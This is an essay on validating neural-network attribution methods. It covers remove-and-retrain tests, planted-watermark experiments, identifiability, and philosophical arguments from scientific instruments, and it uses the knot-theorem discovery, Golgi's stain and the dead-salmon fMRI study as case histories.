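Randomised controls can reveal a method's false positives, but they can't show that it gives the right answer when there is something to find.

ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", addresses a flaw in the deletion test, which feeds a network damaged images unlike those it was trained on. ROAR deletes the top-ranked pixels from every training and test image, trains a new network on the altered training images, and measures how far accuracy falls. Because the new network is trained on damaged images, their unfamiliarity no longer explains a drop in accuracy.

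ROAR measures accuracy on a retrained network, which isn't the network we wanted to explain. Suppose two features are identical and the original network uses only the first. An attribution that gives all the credit to the first feature is correct. But if we delete that feature and retrain, the new network uses the second and accuracy doesn't fall, so ROAR would count the correct attribution as a failure.

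ROAR also favors methods that highlight suppressor variables. In Haufe and colleagues' Example A, a classifier retrained without the suppressor X₂ is less accurate, so highlighting X₂ would raise a method's score.

### Planted watermarks

A test with planted features avoids this problem because the experimenters decide which features are informative. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) used this design to test whether a heatmap like the one that highlighted the copyright tag in the horse classifier's images would highlight such a mark even if the network didn't rely on it.

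They took 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs and made three training sets. In the confounded set, a translucent watermark covered part of the image in 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures, so it helped distinguish dogs from cats. In the balanced set, half the pictures of each animal had the watermark, which made it uninformative. The third set had no watermarks. They trained 25 networks on each set, using five random splits of the data and five sets of initial weights.

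Accuracy here is the probability that a network gives a random dog picture a higher dog score than a random cat picture. The confounded networks scored 0.92 on confounded images but only 0.79 on balanced ones, so they had learned to use the watermark. The balanced networks scored about 0.89 on all three kinds of image, so the watermark made almost no difference to their accuracy.

A heatmap that shows what a network relies on should therefore give the watermark a high score for the confounded networks and a low one for the balanced networks. Clark and colleagues explained every test image with and without the watermark, ignored the signs of the scores, and divided the average score in the watermark's area by the average over the whole image. This ratio was around 1 without the watermark, and around 2 with it for all three kinds of network.

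The table shows how much of the variation in the ratio each factor explained when the researchers compared confounded with balanced networks. The last column shows the watermark's effect on the ratio after they inverted the colour code, so that dark pixels had high values. Gradient SHAP estimates Shapley values from gradients, and LRP's αβ-rule treats positive and negative contributions separately.

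| Method | Watermark present in the image | Watermark informative in training | Effect of watermark with inverted code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeconvNet | 61% | 2% | Raised the ratio |
| Integrated gradients | 70% | 2% | Lowered it |
| Gradient SHAP | 68% | 2% | Lowered it |
| LRP (ε-rule) | 70% | 3% | Lowered it |
| LRP (αβ-rule) | 67% | 3% | Raised the ratio |

Inverting the brightness values doesn't change what the picture shows, and networks trained on the inverted images were about as accurate as before. But integrated gradients with a baseline of zero multiplies an averaged gradient by the pixel's value, and the ε-rule does much the same. When inversion changes a bright pixel's value from 0.9 to 0.1, the multiplier shrinks to a ninth of what it was. The attributions therefore depend partly on how the image file stores brightness.

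A second experiment changed the brightness of whole images of animals and vehicles. For every method except DeconvNet, the share of the score assigned to brightness rose for lighter images and fell for darker ones, whether or not brightness had been a clue during training.

I think the balanced networks are the strongest part of this evidence. The watermark scored even higher in the networks trained without watermarks than in the others, and those scores may be partly correct, although they look like a worse failure. The accuracy of these networks fell from 0.90 on clean images to 0.87 on balanced ones and 0.85 on confounded ones, so an unfamiliar watermark did affect their outputs. A high score could therefore describe the model accurately, even though the watermark has nothing to do with cats or dogs.

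Clark and colleagues used only one type of network and default settings, and by ignoring signs they discarded information that had mattered in Adebayo and colleagues' tests. They also left out occlusion, which would have measured the watermark's effect on the output directly. But they ran LRP with the same settings as the original study of the horse classifier, and it highlighted watermarks that barely affected a network's accuracy. So the original heatmap was a good reason to investigate the tag, but little evidence that the classifier relied on it.

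Conspicuous features can also distort tests of the methods. Clark and colleagues warn that artificial lesions in brain scans may stand out so clearly that a method finds them regardless of what the network has learned. This could be why, in Gjølbye and colleagues' experiment, a simple edge filter came closer to the true lesions than PatternLocal did. Yona and Greenfeld's pairs are better in this respect because the irrelevant baboon is about as conspicuous as the espresso.

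### Whether artificial problems resemble real ones

A scientist might reasonably reply that her data contain no watermarks and that a method's success or failure on cats and dogs is little evidence of how it will perform on cells. The results above partly support her. Guided backpropagation failed on single objects but passed on pairs, and the interpretability score for autoencoders distinguished trained from random networks in only some models.

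A method's failure is easier to generalise when we know what caused it. For example, multiplying by the input favours large values in any dataset, so a geneticist can work out whether this matters for how she encodes DNA. A success is harder to generalise, because the method may have relied on a feature found only in the artificial problem, such as a sharp edge.

Making the problem more realistic makes the right answer less certain. Clark and colleagues used real photographs, so they knew whether the watermark was informative but not which parts of a cat were informative. A randomised control avoids this trade-off because it needs no correct answer, so a scientist can run it on her own network and data. She can often plant a feature in the same data as well.

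### Several explanations that fit equally well

A method can pass all of these tests and still leave open which explanation is right. A question is identifiable if only one explanation of the kind sought fits the available evidence. Méloux and colleagues argue that most questions in interpretability are not identifiable, and that this is the root cause of the field's false discoveries.

The two-feature network from the first section gives a small example. If each feature is 0 or 1, the network outputs 1 whenever at least one of them is 1. Suppose we want a simple rule that predicts its output:

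| Inputs tested | "Output equals x₁" | "Output equals x₂" | "1 if either is 1" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0, 0) and (1, 1) | 2 of 2 correct | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| The same and (1, 0) | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| All four | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

All three rules describe the trained network perfectly on the first two inputs, so comparing them with random networks wouldn't help us choose between them. More inputs eliminate some rules, but if we allow only rules that use one feature, the first two rules are still tied after we have tried every input. To get a single answer, we need both the right inputs and the right kind of rule.

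Méloux and colleagues generalise this by defining an interpretability task by the questions an explanation must answer, the explanations allowed, and a measure of error. The task is identifiable if exactly one allowed explanation has the smallest error. Tasks on large networks often aren't identifiable, because several pathways can each be enough to produce the same behaviour. Two researchers may then report different pathways, and both explanations will pass the same tests.

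These two reports conflict only if each researcher claims to have found *the* mechanism, because "A is sufficient" and "B is sufficient" are both true. Similarly, the effect of switching off one component has one correct value, but the question of where the mechanism resides may have no unique answer. Méloux and colleagues admit that the connection to identifiability is only an analogy until researchers state their questions as formal statistical problems. The analogy also fits some failures better than others. The probe on random BERT correctly showed that sentiment was readable from the numbers, and the error was to treat this as the answer to a different question.

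*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) sets out what else a researcher must show before calling a finding a mechanism. The parts-of-speech result illustrates these requirements. Beating the random networks shows that the middle layers contain information about grammar beyond what random processing preserves. The researcher must then change that information and see whether the network's behaviour changes, since a network can contain information that it never uses. If it does, she still has to find out what operation the information supports, how that operation depends on others, and whether the account holds for other networks trained on the same task.

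An intervention alone can mislead. Hu and colleagues give the example of zebra finches, which stop singing at once when one brain region is temporarily silenced, but whose song is disrupted only for a while when the region is permanently destroyed. The difference arises because the sudden silencing also disturbs regions downstream. Networks can also compensate for damage, so switching off one component measures the whole system's response as well as the component's own role.

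Hu and colleagues add that a mechanism found in a model is only a hypothesis about the world, because the model may not work in the same way as whatever produced its training data. A randomised control can't show whether the two work in the same way. An attribution that highlights age, the suppressor in Haufe and colleagues' medical example, would pass the control, because a trained model uses age and a random one doesn't. Hu and colleagues want researchers to turn such findings into predictions and test them with new data, measurements or interventions that don't depend on the model.

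## The argument that a reliable method needs no theory

Scientists have often relied on instruments before anyone could explain how they worked. Anatomists, for example, mapped nerve cells with Golgi's stain without knowing why it coloured so few of them. If they could trust a stain because of its results, researchers might be able to trust an attribution method for the same reason, even without a proof. This is probably the best general defence of heuristic methods. Its weakness is that users of attribution methods often have no equivalent of the checks that scientists had for those instruments.

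### Microscopes, thermometers and telescopes

In the early 1980s, the philosopher Ian Hacking pointed out that biologists had learned a great deal from microscopes long before Ernst Abbe showed, in the 1870s, that the image depends on diffraction. Hacking thought that building a microscope takes theory but using one doesn't, and he gave practical reasons to believe what a microscope shows. Manufacturers can draw a large grid with labelled squares, shrink it photographically and make it in metal. The tiny grid shows the same labels under a microscope, so the instrument must show shapes of that size correctly. Biologists can also inject a cell and watch the result. Small, dense bodies in blood platelets appear under both an electron microscope and a fluorescence microscope. The two instruments rely on unrelated physical processes, so it would be a strange coincidence if they produced the same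 false image.

Allan Franklin, a physicist turned philosopher of experiment, emphasised calibration. For example, someone with a new kind of spectrometer can first check that it reproduces the known spectral lines of hydrogen. James Woodward argued that data are good evidence if they would probably have been different if the phenomenon had been. Researchers can often show this by checking the instrument's errors on known cases, without a detailed theory of how it produces its data. Tests with planted answers apply the same idea to attribution methods.

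Calibrating an instrument requires cases where the correct reading is already known, and early users of thermometers didn't have any. To check that mercury expands evenly as it warms, you need to know the temperature, and for that you need a thermometer. Hasok Chang's history of the subject describes how Henri Victor Regnault got around this in the 1840s by testing whether thermometers of the same type agreed with one another. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass disagreed at high temperatures, while air thermometers agreed even when he filled them with air of different densities. Regnault therefore preferred air, without needing a theory of heat. The air thermometers might still all have shared an error, but the disagreement among mercury thermometers was enough to rule out mercury as a standard.

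Paul Feyerabend used Galileo's telescope to argue that calibration may not carry over to a new subject. People could check the telescope on Earth by walking up to a distant building they had seen through it, but they couldn't check it that way for Jupiter, and Galileo had no adequate theory of the telescope to justify trusting it there. After a demonstration in Bologna in 1610, one witness complained that the instrument worked wonderfully on Earth but showed single stars as double. A good reply is that the points of light near Jupiter moved as orbiting moons would, and a flaw in a lens wouldn't produce regular orbits.

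Feyerabend's objection is serious for attribution methods. Researchers calibrate these methods on watermarks and artificial lesions, then use them on genomes and brains, where the important features may look nothing like a watermark. The reply on Galileo's behalf also depended on his observations having a pattern that an artefact couldn't easily produce, and a single heatmap rarely has one.

### Reliable models and idealised explanations

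Juan Durán's computational reliabilism extends the argument from instruments to computer models. On this view, a belief can be justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, even if nobody can follow the steps. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) describes the three kinds of evidence that Durán accepts as signs of reliability. The first is technical, such as how well programmers designed and maintained the algorithm. The second comes from scientific practice, including expert assessment and the use of established theory. The third is acceptance across scientific communities. This seems the weakest of the three, because guided backpropagation was popular before Nie and colleagues showed that it largely redraws the image.

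Reliabilism works well for predictions. If a model has forecast rain correctly for years, its next forecast is a reason to take an umbrella, whatever happens inside the model. But the model's record doesn't show that an attribution method explains its forecasts correctly. The method needs its own record of correct explanations, and compiling one requires cases in which someone knows what the model relied on.

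Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, defends explanations of opaque models by comparing them with the explanations human experts give. Inkeri Koskinen argues that scientists can't take responsibility for a system when nobody knows how it reaches its outputs. Peters replies that nobody knows this about human minds either. Suppose a neuroradiologist diagnoses Alzheimer's disease from a scan. She can point to the plaques she saw, describe her training and cite her record of accurate diagnoses. We usually accept these as good reasons, even though she may be wrong about what led her to the diagnosis. Peters thinks that an opaque model with a good post-hoc explanation can in principle give the same sort of reasons.

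This shows that full transparency is too much to ask. However, the neuroradiologist's record supports her diagnosis, not her account of how she reached it. Her colleagues can accept the plaques as evidence because medicine has already connected plaques with the disease. When SHAP highlights a region that no one has connected with the disease, the comparison gives much less reason to accept that region as evidence, and those are the cases where scientists hope to learn something new.

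Emily Sullivan argues that "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence connecting a model to the phenomenon it represents, often limits our understanding of that phenomenon more than the model's opacity does. As Oh explains her view, a model can suggest how something might come about, but it takes scientific evidence about the real causes to turn this into an explanation of how it actually does. Sullivan therefore requires researchers to have evidence from outside a network, but not to understand every weight in it.

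Will Fleisher argues that a method like LIME can give real understanding of a network even though its explanations are partly false. Critics say that such a method can't really explain a network, because its linear model works differently from the network and sometimes makes different predictions. Fleisher replies that scientists learn from models with the same faults. The ideal gas law treats gas molecules as if they didn't attract one another, and a well-known model of why vampire bats share blood assumes an infinite population that reproduces asexually. Such idealisations make a model simple enough to understand, show which factors make little difference, and isolate one causal pattern among many. Fleisher argues that LIME's simplifications do all three.

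Knoks and Raleigh (2025), in *Skepticism about Post-hoc Explainability and Idealized Models*, discuss this comparison between explanations and idealised models. One reason to doubt the comparison is that physicists have measured real gases, so they know when the ideal gas law fails and by how much. Someone who uses LIME can check how well the linear model fits the altered inputs, but learns little from this about other inputs. A score of zero can also mislead, as it did in the two-feature network from the first section. Even a successful defence of LIME as an idealised model would show only that it helps us understand the network, and would not answer Sullivan's question about the link to the world.

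### Discovery and justification

A scientist could accept all these criticisms and still use an attribution method to get ideas. Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, thinks this explains why philosophers are pessimistic about opaque models while scientists keep making progress with them. He uses Hans Reichenbach and Karl Popper's distinction between the context of discovery, in which someone comes up with a claim, and the context of justification, in which they give reasons to believe it.

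Opacity is a problem when scientists present a network's output as a finding, because the reasons for the output are hidden. Duede describes a way of working that avoids this:

1. Assume that two things are related.
2. Collect data on both, and train a network to predict one from the other.
3. Examine how the network behaves.
4. Use what you see to form a conjecture, and repeat the earlier steps to refine it.
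5. Justify the conjecture by means other than those that produced it.

The last step does not depend on whether the network was transparent, or even on whether it was right. Duede says the network's accuracy gives only inductive support, which is enough for deciding what to investigate but usually not enough for a discipline to accept a finding. His main example is a theorem about knots.

### Gradient scores and a theorem about knots

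A mathematical knot is a closed loop in three-dimensional space. Mathematicians study knots through invariants, quantities that are the same for any two equivalent knots. Some invariants are geometric, such as the volume of a curved space associated with the knot. Others are algebraic, such as the signature, a whole number that encodes information about the knot's topology. The two kinds come from different branches of mathematics, and researchers knew of few connections between them.

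In *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI* (2021), Davies, Veličković and colleagues trained a network to predict a knot's signature from a large set of its geometric invariants. According to Duede, the network was right about 78% of the time, compared with 25% for chance. This suggested that the signature and the invariants were related, but not how.

The researchers then used gradients to measure how sensitive the network was to each invariant, and retrained it ten times to see how much the scores varied. The network was most sensitive to three numbers, the longitudinal translation, λ, and the real and imaginary parts of the meridional translation, μ, which together describe the geometry close to the knot. A second network given only these three numbers was almost as accurate as the first.

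With so few numbers to consider, the mathematicians could look for a formula. They defined a new quantity, the natural slope, as the real part of λ/μ, and found that it was close to twice the signature. Their first conjecture was that the difference is never large compared with the volume. For some constants c₁ and c₂, every hyperbolic knot K (the class of knots for which these geometric invariants are defined) would satisfy

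|2σ(K) − slope(K)| < c₁ · vol(K) + c₂

where σ is the signature. Several large datasets, sampled in different ways, supported this. It was false, and the researchers themselves constructed counterexamples from braids of a special form. They then brought in another geometric invariant with a high gradient score, the injectivity radius, which is small when the space has a very narrow part. This time they were able to prove that, for some constant c, every hyperbolic knot satisfies

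|2σ(K) − slope(K)| ≤ c · vol(K) / inj(K)³

The proof doesn't mention the network or its gradients, so anyone can check it without knowing about them. If the scores had pointed to the wrong invariants, the mathematicians would have wasted some time but wouldn't have published a false theorem.

Part of the success was also due to the second network. High gradients showed that the first network was sensitive to three numbers. Training a new network on those numbers alone showed that they contain most of the information about the signature that the networks could find, at least for knots like those in the dataset. The gradients only suggested which numbers to try, so this evidence about knots doesn't depend on whether gradients measure importance.

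Davies and colleagues had a similar success in representation theory, the study of symmetry. They trained a network to calculate certain polynomials from large graphs, then used attribution to find the parts of each graph that mattered most. One kind of edge appeared in those parts more often than in random samples, although the network had never received labels for the kinds of edge. This led the mathematicians to a new way of splitting the graphs, and they proved that the polynomial can be calculated from a particular split. When they published, a more general version of this result was still a conjecture, supported by computer checks of about three million graphs. The first conjecture about knots had also passed large computer checks, so this support is encouraging but well short of a proof.

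These examples show that a heuristic method can help with serious research, but not how often it does. Davies and colleagues chose to report two successes, and failed attempts are less likely to be published. Mathematics is also an unusually favourable case, because once a conjecture is proved, it doesn't matter how it was found. A biologist has to rely on experiments, which can give wrong answers.

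### What a flagged candidate is worth

A method can be useful for discovery but weak as evidence. Suppose a biologist has 1,000 candidate DNA sites, of which 50 affect a gene. An attribution method flags 60% of those 50 sites and 10% of the other 950. It therefore flags 30 sites that affect the gene and 95 that don't, so 24% of the flagged sites affect it.

If the biologist can run 125 experiments, the method is very helpful, because testing the flagged sites will find 30 real ones, while testing 125 sites at random would find about six. But if she skips the experiments and claims that a flagged site affects the gene, she will be wrong about three times out of four. The method also misses 20 of the real sites.

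The same calculation shows that Duede's two contexts aren't completely separate when the justification is an experiment rather than a proof. Suppose, again with invented figures, that her experiment gives a positive result for 90% of real sites and 5% of the others, and that its errors are unrelated to those of the attribution method. After a positive result, a site chosen at random has a 49% chance of being real, while a flagged site has an 85% chance. To judge how much a positive result should convince us, we therefore need to know how reliable the method that suggested the site is.

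Biologists rarely know these rates. If the method flagged 30% of the false sites instead of 10%, only about 10% of the flagged sites would be real. If it flagged 1%, the figure would be 76%. A heatmap would look the same in all three situations. The only way to tell them apart is to calibrate the method, which here means testing a sample of flagged and unflagged sites and counting how many are real. Others could then use that record on similar data, with or without a theory.

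### When several methods agree

A less demanding check is to run several attribution methods and see whether they agree. Peters recommends this, saying that we can be more confident in features if LIME, SHAP and GradCAM all highlight similar ones. He also recommends altering the highlighted features, adding noise and retraining the model. He thinks a combination of methods can provide strong validation, even though none is foolproof.

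Hacking's argument about the two microscopes supports this only if the methods are likely to make different mistakes. The table continues the invented example with a second method with the same error rates as the first. "Independent errors" means that, once we know whether a site is real, one method's result gives no further information about the other's.

| Result | Chance that the site is real |
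| --- | --- |
| One method flags it | 24% |
| Both flag it, with independent errors | 65% |
| Both flag it, but the second always copies the first | 24% |
| Only one flags it, with independent errors | 12% |

Attribution methods are often too similar for their agreement to count as independent evidence. In a ReLU network, LRP's ε-rule and gradient times input give exactly the same scores, so their agreement adds no evidence. Methods that aren't identical can still share an error. In Haufe and colleagues' Example A, most of the popular methods assign importance to the suppressor X₂. A biologist who took such agreement as evidence about a disease would become more confident in a mistaken conclusion.

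Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, try to say when agreement deserves trust. Let X(z) be one method's explanation of an input z and the model's output for it, and let X̂(z) be another method's explanation. The two agree if

d(X(z), φ(X̂(z))) < ε

where φ converts the second explanation into a form comparable with the first, d measures the distance between them, and ε is the largest difference one is willing to accept. The methods must also have the same goal, so it makes no sense to compare an explanation of one decision with an explanation of the whole model.

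Schuster and Boge add that methods can agree for the wrong reasons. If two methods produced the same picture for every input, their agreement on any one input would be no evidence that they are reliable. They therefore require that explanations differ when the inputs or models are sufficiently different. Before comparing methods, they also want each one to give similar explanations for similar cases and different explanations for different ones. This is close to Regnault's test for thermometers, with the added requirement that the readings change when the temperature does.

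Several popular methods fail these requirements. Some heatmaps change when every input is shifted by a constant, even though the network's prediction stays the same. Others stay much the same when random weights replace the trained ones, as Adebayo and colleagues found. The requirements are useful for rejecting methods, but passing them supports a method less than it might seem to. In Example A, gradient times input changes smoothly with the input and differs between models with different weights, but it credits X₂. Schuster and Boge acknowledge that consistency doesn't guarantee correctness. They also say that researchers don't yet know how strongly passing their tests correlates with correctness, and that benchmarks with known answers could show this.

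Methods often disagree. Schuster and Boge cite work in which SHAP and LIME rarely agreed, Krishna and colleagues reported the same problem among methods that practitioners use, and attributions for DNA models can conflict too. Disagreement may mean that one method is wrong, or that the methods measure different things, as the gradient and gradient times input do in the investment example. A user who doesn't know what each method measures can't tell which is the case, and may be tempted to keep the map that looks best. So a definition of what the methods measure is useful even to someone who wants to rely on agreement instead of theory.

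### The field's record

If attribution methods are to earn trust from their record, then the field's record so far counts against them. Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*, describe a cycle in which researchers propose a method, many others adopt it, and later work shows that its explanations don't match what the model does. Their examples include:

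- Attribution scores: later studies found that the methods disagreed, and that their faithfulness depended on the task and the model.
- Pictures of what makes a single unit in an image network respond most strongly: these looked convincing, but experiments with people and theoretical work found that they weren't much help in identifying what the unit does.
- Probes for grammar in language models: untrained models or randomised data gave similarly high scores.
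- Attention weights, which show how much a network draws on each position in a text: researchers read them as the importance of each word, but by that stage the network may already have mixed information from several words.

Madsen and colleagues conclude that without guarantees, nobody can know when a faithful post-hoc method has been found. They don't think models with built-in explanations solve the problem, since attention was supposed to provide such explanations. They also reject attractive pictures as evidence that a method is faithful, because people don't know what a correct explanation would look like.

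The objection is strong against trusting a new method because it seems sensible, since the earlier ones did too, but it is weaker against a method that researchers have calibrated for a particular use. Most of the failures on the list concern faithfulness across many tasks and models, and a method with a poor general record could still be good at finding binding sites in one kind of DNA model. The list also doesn't include how often attributions led to hypotheses that experiments later confirmed, which is the rate that matters for discovery. Madsen and colleagues themselves suggest that post-hoc explanations are suitable for drug discovery, where physical experiments can test the resulting hypotheses.

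One of their proposals is to train the network from the start on inputs with parts missing. This would make calibration easier, because the damaged inputs in a deletion test would no longer be unfamiliar to the network. Researchers could then measure the faithfulness of any attribution more directly and search for the one that scores best, though they would still be testing claims about the model.

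### From the model to the phenomenon

Oh's 2024 paper defends post-hoc methods against critics who say that approximate explanations can't produce scientific knowledge. Oh replies that science depends on approximations, and proposes two principles. "Mediated understanding" means that knowledge comes from a cycle in which an explanation suggests a hypothesis, which experts interpret using what they already know and test against data. "Bounded factivity" means that an explanation can be true within stated limits, as long as its users remember what it leaves out.

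The paper's main example is a study of type 2 diabetes by Klein and colleagues. They trained networks to recognise the disease from stained sections of human pancreas and used several methods to see which parts of the tissue mattered. Most research on the disease concentrates on beta cells, which make insulin. The best network relied instead on two other types of cell and on nerve tissue. The explanations also highlighted fat cells near the islets, the clusters that contain the hormone-producing cells. The researchers then measured the distance from islets to fat cells directly and found that it was shorter in people with diabetes, after adjusting for age, sex, body mass index and differences between groups of patients.

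Here the attribution suggested what to measure, and the measurement supported the claim that islets are closer to fat cells in diabetes. That claim can be true whether or not the heatmaps were faithful. Oh also says that the network's reliance on other cells challenges the focus on beta cells, but that conclusion has less support. A stain can help a network recognise a disease because it shows a consequence of the disease, or because it helps to correct for something else, as age does in Haufe and colleagues' example. Klein and colleagues suggest that fat cells affect the islets by releasing substances nearby. This is also still a hypothesis, since a difference in distance doesn't show which change came first.

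Oh admits that the argument rests on one case study and that "bounded factivity" has no measurable criteria yet. Two years later, Oh drew a narrower conclusion with Helen Jin in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026). They argue that even if a model predicted reliably and an explanation described it faithfully, this wouldn't justify a claim about how the phenomenon works. Reliability is judged by comparing the model's predictions with outcomes, and faithfulness by comparing the explanation with the model. Neither test compares the model's workings with those of the phenomenon.

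They support this with three cases, each harder to detect than the one before. The first is a real case, in which DeGrave and colleagues studied networks that detected a viral infection from chest X-rays. They found that the networks relied partly on the markers that label the left and right sides of the image. Swapping these markers between images changed the output much more than swapping random patches of the same size. The explanations were faithful, but the markers predicted infection only because the positive and negative images came from different sources. Testing on more data exposed the problem, because the networks lost about half their performance in new hospitals.

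In the second case, more data doesn't help. Suppose that sick patients lie differently from healthy ones for an X-ray in every hospital that anyone can test. A network that detects position and a network that detects the disease will then make the same predictions, so no accuracy test can tell them apart. An image of a single sick patient positioned like a healthy one could, but to get it, researchers would have to alter an image or find a ward where everyone lies the same way. To do that, they must already suspect that position matters.

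In the third case, the model matches the phenomenon on every possible input. Even then, two networks could produce the same outputs through different internal steps, with only one network's steps resembling the real process. A scientist with the right network and a scientist with the wrong one would have equally good evidence of reliability and faithfulness. The first scientist's belief about the mechanism would be true only by luck, and Oh and Jin say that such a belief isn't knowledge.

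The third case is a strong argument against inferring a mechanism from a network's internal steps, but a weaker one against attribution. Integrated gradients, for example, depends only on how outputs change with inputs once the baseline is fixed. If the model and the phenomenon responded identically to every change, the scores would be correct for both. But those changes would have to include interventions in the world, such as suppressing a patient's symptom, which ordinary prediction doesn't test.

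Researchers could instead build known causes into the model, so that it can only represent mechanisms of the right kind. Oh and Jin accept that a faithful explanation might then describe the phenomenon, but only because the researchers put that knowledge in. They also think that an attribution needs outside support even to count as a serious hypothesis. This support could come from established theory that makes it plausible, from similar systems whose workings are already known, or from an experiment that could test it. They leave open how much support would turn the hypothesis into a finding.

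## Unexplained methods in neuroscience

Neuroscientists have often drawn conclusions from methods they couldn't fully explain. Later experiments confirmed some of these conclusions and overturned others, so we can ask in each case whether a theory of the method would have helped.

### Golgi's stain

In 1873 the Italian physician Camillo Golgi published a way to turn nerve cells black. He hardened pieces of brain in potassium dichromate and then soaked them in silver nitrate. A dark deposit filled a few cells down to their finest branches and left the rest almost transparent. By the usual estimates, between 1% and 5% of cells take the stain. The method is useful because so few cells stain. Brain tissue is so densely packed that if every cell turned black, an anatomist could not tell one from another.

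Nobody knew why the Golgi stain marked some cells and not their neighbours, but anatomists had good reason to trust the shapes they saw. The same kinds of cell appeared in the same places in one animal after another, and stray silver deposits were unlikely to form the same complex branches every time. Much later, researchers injected dyes into single cells and found the same shapes.

It was harder to tell whether the cells were joined. Golgi thought that axons, the long fibres that carry signals away from nerve cells, merged into a continuous net. Santiago Ramón y Cajal, a Spanish anatomist who took up the stain in 1887, concluded that nerve cells are separate and that their fibres end freely, close to other cells. He got clearer results than Golgi by staining the tissue twice and using embryos and young animals, whose axons don't yet have the fatty sheath that keeps the stain out. Golgi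 wasn't convinced, and when the two men shared a Nobel Prize in 1906, he used his lecture to attack Cajal's view.

The stain alone couldn't settle whether nerve cells are separate or fused. A black fibre might stop because the fibre ends or because the silver went no further, and two black fibres that meet might be fused or just overlapping. Cajal's side could argue that a cell must have an edge because the deposit fills one cell and stops. But this follows only if the deposit would have spread through any opening into the next cell, and nobody could support that without knowing how the deposit grows. A theory of the stain would have helped here, although anatomists didn't need one to trust the shapes.

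Other methods supplied the missing evidence. In the late 1880s, Wilhelm His found that nerve fibres in embryos grow out of individual cells. August Forel argued that damage to a nerve cell destroys that cell and its fibres but usually spares its neighbours, which would be surprising if the cells formed one continuous net. In 1907 Ross Harrison watched fibres grow out of frog embryo tissue in a dish. Electron microscopes settled the question in the 1950s by showing a complete membrane around each cell and a gap of about 20 nanometres where two cells communicate. An ordinary light microscope can't resolve much below 200 nanometres, so neither Golgi nor Cajal could have seen the gap with any stain.

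Cajal was mostly right that neurons are separate cells, but tiny channels connect the insides of some neurons, and in 2023 Pawel Burkhardt and colleagues described a nerve net in a comb jelly whose neurons are fused.

The chemistry is now partly understood. In 1971 a Danish group used X-ray diffraction to identify the deposit as silver chromate, which forms when silver ions meet chromate ions:

2Ag⁺ + CrO₄²⁻ → Ag₂CrO₄

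The crystals seem to start at a few points and grow through the inside of a cell. There is still no accepted explanation for why they start in one cell and not in the next, and this matters for claims based on counting stained cells. If a region contains equal numbers of two types of cell, and the stain picks out 4% of one type and 1% of the other, an anatomist who counted black cells would conclude that the first type was four times as common. The claim that neurons are separate doesn't depend on such counts.

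### A dead salmon in a scanner

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures a signal that depends on how much oxygen the blood carries. Active brain tissue receives more fresh blood than it needs, so the signal rises a few seconds after the neurons become active. Researchers divide the brain into small blocks called voxels and test whether the signal in each one changed during a task.

In 2009 Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead Atlantic salmon in a scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge what the people were feeling. They searched 8,064 voxels for a difference in signal between the photographs and rest, with a threshold of p < 0.001 at each voxel and a minimum cluster size of three voxels. Sixteen voxels passed, including a cluster in the brain cavity.

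At a threshold of 0.001, about 8 of 8,064 voxels will pass by chance. Noise in neighbouring voxels is correlated, so false positives tend to form clumps that look like active regions. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging* describes this uncorrected threshold as the common standard in early studies, although a human scan can involve more than 100,000 tests and so produce up to 100 false positives.

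A correction for multiple comparisons makes the threshold depend on the number of tests. The simplest, the Bonferroni correction, divides the acceptable error rate by that number, which here gives 0.05/8,064, or about 0.000006. Bennett's group used two less crude methods, one that limits the chance of any false positive in the whole scan and one that limits the expected share of false positives among the voxels reported. No active voxels remained with either method.

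In Live Science's *Dead Salmon 'Responds' to Pictures of People*, Bennett said he wanted to encourage the "minority of researchers" who still reported uncorrected results to change. *An Updated Survey on Statistical Thresholding and Sample Size of fMRI Studies* cites a count of 241 studies from 2007 to 2012, of which 41% reported no formal correction. In the survey's own count of 388 studies from 2017, about 96% had corrected their results.

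Bloggers took the salmon as evidence that fish have souls, and scientists have misread it too. *Go Figure* complains that people still cite it as proof that fMRI itself is unreliable. But the full report, Bennett, Baird and colleagues' *Neural Correlates of Interspecies Perspective Taking in the Post-Mortem Atlantic Salmon*, is subtitled as an argument for proper correction. *Go Figure* partly blames this on the report's only picture, which shows the false clusters. The corrected result, with no clusters, appears only in the text.

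### When the correction was wrong

Correcting for multiple comparisons solves the problem only if the correction is valid. Testing every voxel separately can be too strict, because neighbouring voxels usually rise and fall together, so many researchers test clusters instead. They mark every voxel above an initial threshold, then ask whether any group of adjoining marked voxels is too large to have arisen by chance. The reasoning, according to *Deficient approaches to human neuroimaging*, is that noise is less likely to push two neighbouring voxels over the threshold than one.

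To judge whether a cluster is too large to be due to chance, you need to know how large clusters get without any real effect. The standard software packages calculated this from random field theory, a branch of mathematics that describes smooth random patterns. In 2016 Anders Eklund, Thomas Nichols and Hans Knutsson checked the calculation against real scans. They analysed scans of 499 healthy people at rest as if the people had been doing a task. They also compared randomly chosen groups. Since there was no task and no real difference between the groups, only about 5% of the analyses should have found a significant cluster. Over nearly three million analyses, some settings gave false positives up to 70% of the time.

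Tests of individual voxels had false-positive rates near or below 5%. The rates for clusters were too high mainly because the software assumed that the correlation between voxels falls quickly with distance, following a bell curve. In real scans it falls more slowly, so noise produces large clusters more often than this assumption implies.

In a fair reply defending the theory, *Analysis of family‐wise error rates in statistical parametric mapping* argues that the cluster test fails only when the initial threshold is lenient. It adds that this failure was already well known and is consistent with random field theory, whose formulas are approximations. Eklund's group had also found much better results with an initial threshold of 0.001 than with the more lenient 0.01. The cluster test therefore had a formal justification, but many users had ignored its conditions. Mueller, Lepsien and colleagues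 (2017), in *Cluster failure*, a commentary that shares its title with the 2016 paper, add that the results also depend heavily on the voxel size to which researchers resample their scans.

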